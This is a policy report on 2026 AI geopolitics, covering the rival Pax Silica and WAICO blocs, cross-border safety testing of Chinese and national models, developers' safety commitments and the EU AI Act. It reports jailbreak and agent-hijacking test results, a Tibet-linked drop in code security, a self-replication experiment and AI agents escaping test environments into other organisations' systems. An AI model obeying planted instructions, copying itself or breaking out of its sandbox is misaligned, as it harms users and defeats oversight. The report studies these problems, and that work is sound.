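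SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, gives the fullest list of WAICO's members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The 37 countries include Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Malaysia and Serbia. WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Members can expect training, joint research and help finding suppliers for the AI they need. WAICO also plans to support the UN's work on AI.

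Neither SESEC nor the ministry mentions any duty to buy Chinese technology or adopt Chinese standards. Such a duty might hardly be needed, because most members have little AI industry of their own, and an organisation that matches them with suppliers will probably send much of the business to Chinese companies. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. The organisation was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it, so there is no record to judge by yet.

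TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. On that view, many members joined to get help and a say in the rules, and could still want to keep using American products.

### The unsent letter and Kazakhstan

Helberg at first played down any need for countries to choose sides. In January, he suggested that he did not want a "purity test" for partners that also work with China, because anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends", according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026).

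By August, however, the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that came close to imposing one. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes the draft as calling Pax Silica a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed American official confirmed that this was meant to stop countries from belonging to both. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that the department had not sent the letter by early November and could still change it.

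The quoted wording concerns signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, so it is unclear what Bahrain, which signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, would have to avoid. It also rules out membership in another group only if that group's expectations conflict with American ones, and WAICO has so far announced few expectations. If the department sends the letter, it will add a condition that neither American text contains.

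Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed in Washington on 25 June and in Shanghai three weeks later. In *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), the Government of Kazakhstan says it wants the Americans to provide investment, technology and a way to move from exporting raw minerals to processing them. China is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, cites the political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, who doubts that Kazakhstan would give up working with China on AI.

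Kazakhstan mixes suppliers as well as memberships. It developed its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, and it gives teachers access to AI through OpenAI licences. Alekeyev thinks this gives the country leverage, but he also thinks the draft letter shows how little room it has to manoeuvre.

The United States has a reason to keep Kazakhstan in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactor operators received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The article argues that what matters is whether Kazakhstan's commitments to WAICO affect particular Pax Silica projects. They might if, for example, a Chinese company ran a data centre full of American chips. Training Kazakh officials in Shanghai would be much less of a problem.

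Still, the two groups share only one member, whereas about five countries would be in both if 25 had joined one group and 37 the other at random. Governments are clearly sorting themselves to some extent, but largely according to existing alliances and rivalries. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus were under American arms embargoes long before WAICO existed, and most of Pax Silica's first signatories were American allies.

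Other groupings have split between the two. In South-East Asia, Singapore and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and four others joined WAICO. India and Brazil, partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, are also on different sides. More than a hundred states belong to neither, even if the EU's signature counts for all its members. They include Mexico, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Canada, although Canada attended the first Pax Silica summit as a guest.

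### A third stack

Some people want these countries, along with some that have already joined a group, to build a shared "third stack" of chips, data centres and models so that neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off their access to AI. These middle powers already supply chipmaking machines and memory, and the Gulf states could supply money. But they lack a designer of leading AI chips and cloud companies as large as America's, so a third stack would at first rely on many American parts and would increase its members' bargaining power long before it made them independent.

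Paying for a shared frontier model is a collective-action problem. As a made-up example, suppose the model costs €20 billion and ten countries would each get €3 billion of value from it. If all ten pay €2 billion, each gains €1 billion. But if they publish the weights, a country that pays nothing still gets €3 billion of value. If only six countries pay, each owes €3.3 billion and loses money, so the project needs at least seven.

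Suppose that the United States offers each country a separate deal worth a guaranteed €0.5 billion if it stays out. A country that expects a refund if the project collapses should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 50%. If it would instead lose its €2 billion, the chance has to be above 83%. Every country that takes the American deal makes success less likely for the rest. Keeping the model closed would stop free riding, but the members would then have to agree on who gets access, where to put the data centres and who may order a shutdown.

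Through Pax Silica, the United States is competing for the countries that a third stack would need most. Japan, South Korea, India, Germany and the UAE have all signed. Bean calls it a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which the United States combines a common declaration with separate agreements with each partner, and he thinks Washington wants to keep countries from pursuing digital sovereignty. The declaration doesn't forbid the signatories from building a stack together, but the American offer makes doing so less urgent.

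Chinese open-weight models are another substitute. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects calls for AI sovereignty to push much of the world towards them "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). A government worried about losing access to American models can download a Chinese one today and run it at home, for far less than its share of the cost of building a new one.

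Europe has taken the most concrete step towards a third stack. Since 2018, the EU and participating countries have jointly bought supercomputers through EuroHPC, and researchers and companies in those countries can apply to use them. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 and runs on Nvidia chips. EuroHPC shows that states can share the cost and use of data centres, but it relied on the EU's institutions and budget. A shared frontier model would cost more, and partners outside Europe would first have to build similar institutions.

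### Does membership decide what a country can use?

So far, signing Pax Silica has not exempted countries from US restrictions on AI. The American chip rule of November 2026 applies to Singapore, a founding signatory, just as it does to Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which are in WAICO, and Thailand, which is in neither. In June, the US government cut off British and Japanese users from Fable along with everyone else, although both countries had signed Pax Silica six months earlier.

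Countries also build on models from the other bloc. Indonesia has used American models, and Singapore has used Chinese ones. The United States does not treat the blocs as fixed either. According to Bean, the second phase of the ports project that began in Panama is to include Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO.

The United States once designed something close to a bloc. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 would have let 18 close partners buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept a near-total ban on sales to China, Russia and others. The Trump administration soon abandoned the rule. Pax Silica has no comparable list of privileges.

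For now, both groups are loose associations. Countries are being sorted diplomatically, and this could start to affect their access to AI if either power tied its best technology to membership. Washington could exempt Pax Silica's members from chip licences or refuse licences to countries that stay in WAICO. Haidar notes that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. It could exempt WAICO's members. Sending the August letter would matter much less than either step, unless Washington also told Kazakhstan what it would lose by staying in both groups.

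## Do safety tests reach models built in other countries?

People use models from both blocs, so a government often has to judge whether a foreign company's model is safe. Suppose a health ministry in Nairobi wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison. It needs access to the model, a set of test questions, people who know both toxicology and Kiswahili, and somebody who will act if the model fails. Borders can make all four harder to get, and the obstacles differ between closed and open-weight models.

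| What a test needs | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer or its government can refuse, or allow only the filtered public version | Anyone can download it, but the largest models need a rack of advanced chips |
| Test questions | They may pass through the developer's servers, so a tester might hold back secret ones | The tester can keep them on its own machines |
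| Expertise | Specialists in weapons and hacking are scarce, and security agencies share little of what they know | The same |
| Somebody to act | The developer can fix the model for every user, but a foreign government may be unable to make it do so | The developer can't recall copies, so each government has to warn or restrict its own users |

To find out the worst a model can do, testers need to run it without its filters. British and American government testers had such access to closed American models in July 2026. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to get the same access, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't even sell to customers in China.

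Open weights remove most of these obstacles. The US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its V4 Pro model. CAISI (2026) ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. But CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

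### Ten institutes and three joint exercises

CAISI and UK AISI are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They belong to a network founded in November 2024. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, according to UK AISI (2026). China is not a member. Its nearest equivalent to a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a group of universities and research centres that first appeared in February 2025.

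In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NAAIMES (2026) describes its work as strengthening the science behind evaluations. In July 2026 it published advice for third-party evaluators (testers who don't work for the developer).

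Members have run three joint exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024, in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, multilingual ability, and a tendency to add facts that were not in a text it was given.

The second, led by Singapore in February 2025, tested safeguards. Participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and were usually a little weaker outside English. A language model marked the answers and people checked its marks, but the two agreed less well in some languages than in others. An institute that relied on automatic marking could therefore misjudge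 a model in the languages where its staff were least able to notice the errors.

Gaps between languages have been much larger in the past. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 answered about 1% of a set of harmful requests in English and about half of them in Zulu. OpenAI replaced that model long ago, but a developer that tests only in English could still miss a gap like this.

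The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a tester has to follow a long series of actions. The participants were more interested in working out how to test agents than in ranking the models.

These exercises have produced shared methods, but they don't oblige any member to accept another's results. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises include every member except the United States, which does take part in the network's meetings. CAISI (2026) says it will use those meetings to "advocate for U.S. interests".

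### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about those from any other foreign country. The table gives its main results for five models, including those from the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the newest.

| Published | Model | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
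| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model until then, but well behind GPT-5 on hacking | Not reported |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32% on a test of writing exploits, against an average of 76% for the best American models | Did not stop the model attempting attacks |

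The most worrying results on safeguards come from the 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models. CAISI tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to obey than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

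The claim that V4 Pro is eight months behind comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

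The lag is about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. Both sets of figures can be accurate because DeepSeek reported different benchmarks. V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek didn't report, including some that CAISI keeps private. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. A developer may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work.

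For Kimi K3, the British and American testers looked only at hacking. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 never managed to take full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models 28.5. But K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could break into a small, poorly defended network if somebody gave it a way in. (The simulated network had no human defenders, and K3 paid no penalty for setting off alarms.)

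Publishing quickly limits how thorough such tests can be. The K3 assessment came out a week after the model and was presented as preliminary. CAISI's fuller report on GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days would be enough to run automated tests, but probably not for specialists to explore what a determined attacker could do.

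Some faults might escape even a thorough test. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A year earlier, the American security company CrowdStrike found a possible example in DeepSeek's R1, which wrote insecure code 19% of the time in ordinary conditions but 27% of the time when the request said the software was for an industrial plant in Tibet. A tester would have to mention Tibet in a programming test to notice the difference. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had intended it.

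### Are the tests partisan?

CAISI is not neutral. It has since been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to assess "adversary" systems and help ensure American dominance of international standards. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

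Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accuses the institute of turning open science into a security scare. Hartford, who develops open models himself, points out that the DeepSeek report contains no evidence of malicious code, hidden backdoors or stolen data. This is a fair objection to how officials presented the report, but it doesn't answer the results on jailbreaks and hijacking, which concern weak safeguards rather than malicious intent. The choice of tests is also open to criticism, because CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party, but its summary mentions no equivalent test for official American claims.

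Comparisons with American models are harder to check. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models behind the 76% average were unnamed. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the American half of the test, although anyone with enough chips can download K3 and repeat its half.

Still, CAISI has published several findings that favor Chinese models. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the Chinese model was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI (2025) described Kimi K2 Thinking as highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. CAISI's test results therefore seem more trustworthy than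 the political statements about them. British participation in the K3 test adds some credibility, although Britain is an American ally. UK AISI has also run its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

Secrecy may become a bigger problem for other countries than bias. The June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary testing also called for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Later that month Budd (2026), a US senator, cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked the White House to let it continue. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July, so any such order did not cover all its findings. In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the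 administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

### Who acts on a foreign test?

The K3 assessment found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights four days later. Neither institute had any authority over a company in Beijing, so they could only warn people.

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. The foreign test may have influenced this decision, but China's government had also proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware a week before the announcement. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because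 users can retrain a model to stop it refusing, but teaching it an ability it never learned takes more data and work.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers test American models too. In late 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai asked agents built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen to start a working copy of themselves on the same computer. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%, so the Chinese model came out as the more dangerous on the same test. The test was much easier than a real escape would be, because the agents did not have to steal their own weights or break into another machine.

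In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory compared American and Chinese models on hacking, biology, manipulation, deception and other risks. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", the thresholds for intolerable danger, though many were in a middle zone that called for stronger precautions. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has also published risk scores for models from both countries. These groups can test Llama as freely as CAISI can test DeepSeek, but with closed American models they are limited to what the public version will answer.

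The two sides agree most about tests of ability. DeepSeek and CAISI both report results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and they got the same score for V4 Pro. They have no equally well-established common test of safeguards. Hacking would be a good subject for the first one, since both governments now treat it as a danger and the browser test used on K3 is public. Tests for biological weapons would be much harder to share, because people could learn something dangerous from good questions.

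### Home-grown models in Seoul's tests

Smaller countries' models get far less attention from foreign governments. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Seoul National University tested how accurately such models answer questions about their own countries and whether they are safe. They gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. The table shows the results for every language except English, in which GPT-4o got every question right. Llama3-8B, a small American model, appears in the last column because the Thai and Swedish developers built their models on it.

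| Language | Home-grown model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% | 38% |
| Thai | Typhoon | 46% | 73% | 47% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 (from Sweden) | 61% | 95% | 62% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% | 46% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o in its own language. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 predictably lost to the much larger GPT-4o, but they also scored about a point below the Llama model they were built from. Extra training on Thai and Nordic material did not help them with these questions.

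Native speakers rated HyperClovaX somewhat more favorably. Chae and colleagues asked them to rate the models' answers to questions about local customs and their continuations of passages from famous novels, without telling them which model had written what. For cultural fit in Korean, GPT-4o scored higher on customs (4.8 out of 5, against 4.3 for HyperClovaX), and HyperClovaX scored higher on fiction (4.7 against 4.3). There were only 15 raters across all six languages, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The gap on Norwegian customs, where GPT-4o scored 5.0 and Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8, is less likely to be due to chance.

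For the safety test, the researchers wrote ten harmful requests about crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They disguised each request in 75 ways and collected 750 answers from each of the smaller models. Llama3-8B complied 15.6% of the time, while models from smaller companies that mainly serve their home markets complied between 32.2% and 73.6% of the time. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 were two to three times as vulnerable as Llama3-8B itself.

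That comparison is the most useful part of the study because it shows the same model before and after a national project adapted it. Earlier research found that further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new material is harmless, because it changes the weights the original developer adjusted for safety. A government that adapts a foreign model therefore can't assume that the new version has kept the original's safeguards.

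The exact percentages are less reliable, because all 750 answers came from ten requests and one method of attack. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could change the ranking. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, are now badly out of date.

### How many national projects publish safety tests?

Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or Nordic-Llama3. The developers of HyperClovaX, Exaone, Mistral and Qwen discussed safety in technical reports, but it was unclear whether their precautions carried over to later versions.

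No public register lists safety tests for national models, so there is no reliable count for 2025 and 2026. At least three projects published results in those years. Apertus's Swiss developers tested it for bias, toxic language and its responses to harmful requests. The report on K-EXAONE, which LG developed for South Korea's national AI programme, included a safety test that took account of Korean concerns. K2 Think's developers in Abu Dhabi reported how well it refused dangerous requests and resisted jailbreaks. Each developer chose its own tests, so a ministry could not use the scores to decide which model was safest.

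A developer's own tests can also miss weaknesses that an outsider finds quickly. Soon after K2 Think's release in September 2025, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI reported getting past its safeguards.

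## Do international safety rules and commitments reach every major developer?

A safety test protects people only if the developer has promised to act on a bad result or a government can make it act. The leading American developers have all made some such promise, and EU law binds any company that offers a model in Europe. Most Chinese developers have promised less. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model kept attempting attacks in the British and American tests, is not on any of the main lists of companies that have made safety commitments.

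### Who has signed what

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and which ones it would consider intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level. MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

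In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments of their own through the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way to meet compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act.

The table shows which developers are on each list. The last column is based on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and on newer information about nine developers from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

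| Home | Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | Chinese commitments | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Meta | Yes | Declined | No | Yes |
| United States | xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | No | Yes |
| China | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Yes | No | Yes | None listed |
| China | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent | No | No | Yes | None listed |
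| China | Moonshot | No | No | No | None listed |
| Europe | Mistral (France) | Yes | Yes | No | None listed |
| Europe | Aleph Alpha (Germany) | No | Yes | No | None listed |
| Gulf | G42 (UAE) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gulf | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Yes | No | No | None listed |
| South Korea | Naver | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Samsung | Yes | No | No | Only for AI on devices |
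| South Korea | LG | No | No | No | None listed |
| India | Sarvam | No | No | No | None listed |

The lists have different dates, and a "no" means only that the name is missing. The Chinese list gives the first signatories, so it may omit later ones. METR's list dates from December 2025 and could have missed a framework in Chinese or Korean. (One Chinese framework does exist, but it comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, not from a company in the table.)

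Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that more Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments would lay the groundwork for a global industry consensus. MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. By December, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. France's Mistral and America's Inflection had not published one either, so nationality does not fully explain the failures to publish.

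AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. Both include safety teams, testing before release and openness about a model's limits. But the Chinese text lacks the strongest part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop if a model's risks can't be kept within set limits. It calls for companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but doesn't specify what happens when a model crosses one. An expanded version, CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier models.

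The Future of Life Institute found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades are likely to be harsh, but anyone can check these changes in the companies' documents.

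Even a published safety framework may not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on METR's list and found that a company that adopted the best practices of all the others would score 54%, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

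The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. This includes selling access over the internet and publishing weights that Europeans can download. DeepSeek and Meta therefore have the same basic duties as the companies that signed the code, but they have to prove compliance in another way.

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Under the code, the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model has systemic risk.

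These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly, and order a developer to fix it, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million, while a start-up with €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

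The first cases are likely to concern American companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. By October the AI Office was asking questions (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

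Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Their argument is strong if the agents ran on unreleased models. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to address dangers that arise during development. An agent that breaks into a real company is plainly operating in real world conditions, though its developers never meant to test it there. If the agents ran on models already on sale in Europe, developers would find it much harder to rely on the exemption.

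### A model that nobody sells in Europe

The Act gives the EU very little power over a model that its developer never offers there. If an American laboratory used its best model only in its own offices, or a Chinese company sold one only in China, the Commission could not examine or fine either developer under the rules on general-purpose models, even if a criminal used the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The Act can apply to some foreign applications, such as a Texan company's AI system that screens job applicants for a German employer, because the employer uses the results in the EU. But the duties in that case concern hiring, not whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

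A developer can also publish a model's weights and exclude Europe in the licence, as Meta and Tencent have done. The Commission's guidelines then transfer the legal duties for the model to any company that builds it into a product for the European market. That company may know very little about how the developer trained the model, so it could struggle to meet them.

Enforcement is also harder against a developer with no staff or property in Europe. The Commission could order a Chinese company to withdraw an open-weight model, and websites and app stores might remove it, but copies already downloaded would keep working. The threat of exclusion from the European market works best on companies that want customers there, and even they can withhold a product rather than comply.

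### Forums open to both sides

Americans and Chinese have met in several forums on AI. None has produced a binding rule.

| Forum | United States | China | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Non-binding declaration |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Non-binding declaration, and the companies' commitments |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Non-binding statement |
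| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Non-binding declaration |
| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition, February 2026 | Did not back it | Backed it | Scientific review |
| UN scientific panel, appointed in February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour | Yearly reports without policy instructions |

The United States and China have seldom agreed for long on international AI commitments. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including both, and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Six months later, only ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and China was not among them. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Almost 90 countries and organisations,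 including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi declaration, but it was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has been better at keeping specialists from both sides together. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. It reviews the evidence without recommending particular policies, which probably makes it easier for governments to support. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2026) noted with approval that the review cited the 17 Chinese companies' commitments.

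The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and may not deal with military AI. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Two of the experts are American, so the panel still has access to American science, but the US government's opposition makes it less likely to act on the panel's findings.

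Britain now wants to try again through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

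The G20 is a good forum for the compact because it includes the home governments of every developer in the table above except the two from the UAE. But it works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and no government has yet signed anything. The compact would add the most if it got China and the United States to accept the same duty to report incidents, because the companies' existing promises differ on details like this.

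China and the United States also launched a direct dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Two governments can agree faster than 20, but their agreement would not include developers in Paris, Abu Dhabi and Seoul.

### One institution or many?

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject with no single authority above them. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) applied the term to AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* after finding that international organisations had launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than national authorities had. Since then, governments have added the summits, the UN bodies, the network of AI safety institutes and China's WAICO.

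In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined the history of trade, climate and other treaties to assess whether one central institution would work better.

A strong argument for a central body is the influence it can have. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. Separate institutions can also undo each other's work. The 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper, especially for poor countries that can't send experts to many separate meetings.

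One argument against a central body is that agreement can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Lobbyists can also capture a central body more easily, because they need to influence only one institution, and its public failure could discredit later attempts. It also usually has to choose between having many members and having strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

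Cihon and colleagues were undecided about forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution suits it. The United States used it to move intellectual property into the trade system over the objections of developing countries, but campaigners used it to ban landmines after the official talks stalled. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but a bad one could be worse than none. They advise watching whether the existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps.

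Events since 2020 fit the paper's warning about a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. The Delhi declaration has almost 90 supporters but requires nothing of them, while the AI Act has real penalties but was made by only 27 countries. The Act also shows a way around the trade-off that the paper did not consider. A large market can apply its own strict rules to any foreign company that wants to sell there, without asking that company's government to sign a treaty.

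The United States has also continued to forum shop. It blocked a Franco-Canadian plan for an international AI panel at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. In 2026 it voted against the UN's panel while building up Pax Silica and talking to Beijing separately. Later events fit the paper's claim about speed less well. China founded WAICO only a year after proposing it, though without the United States and with few known duties for members.

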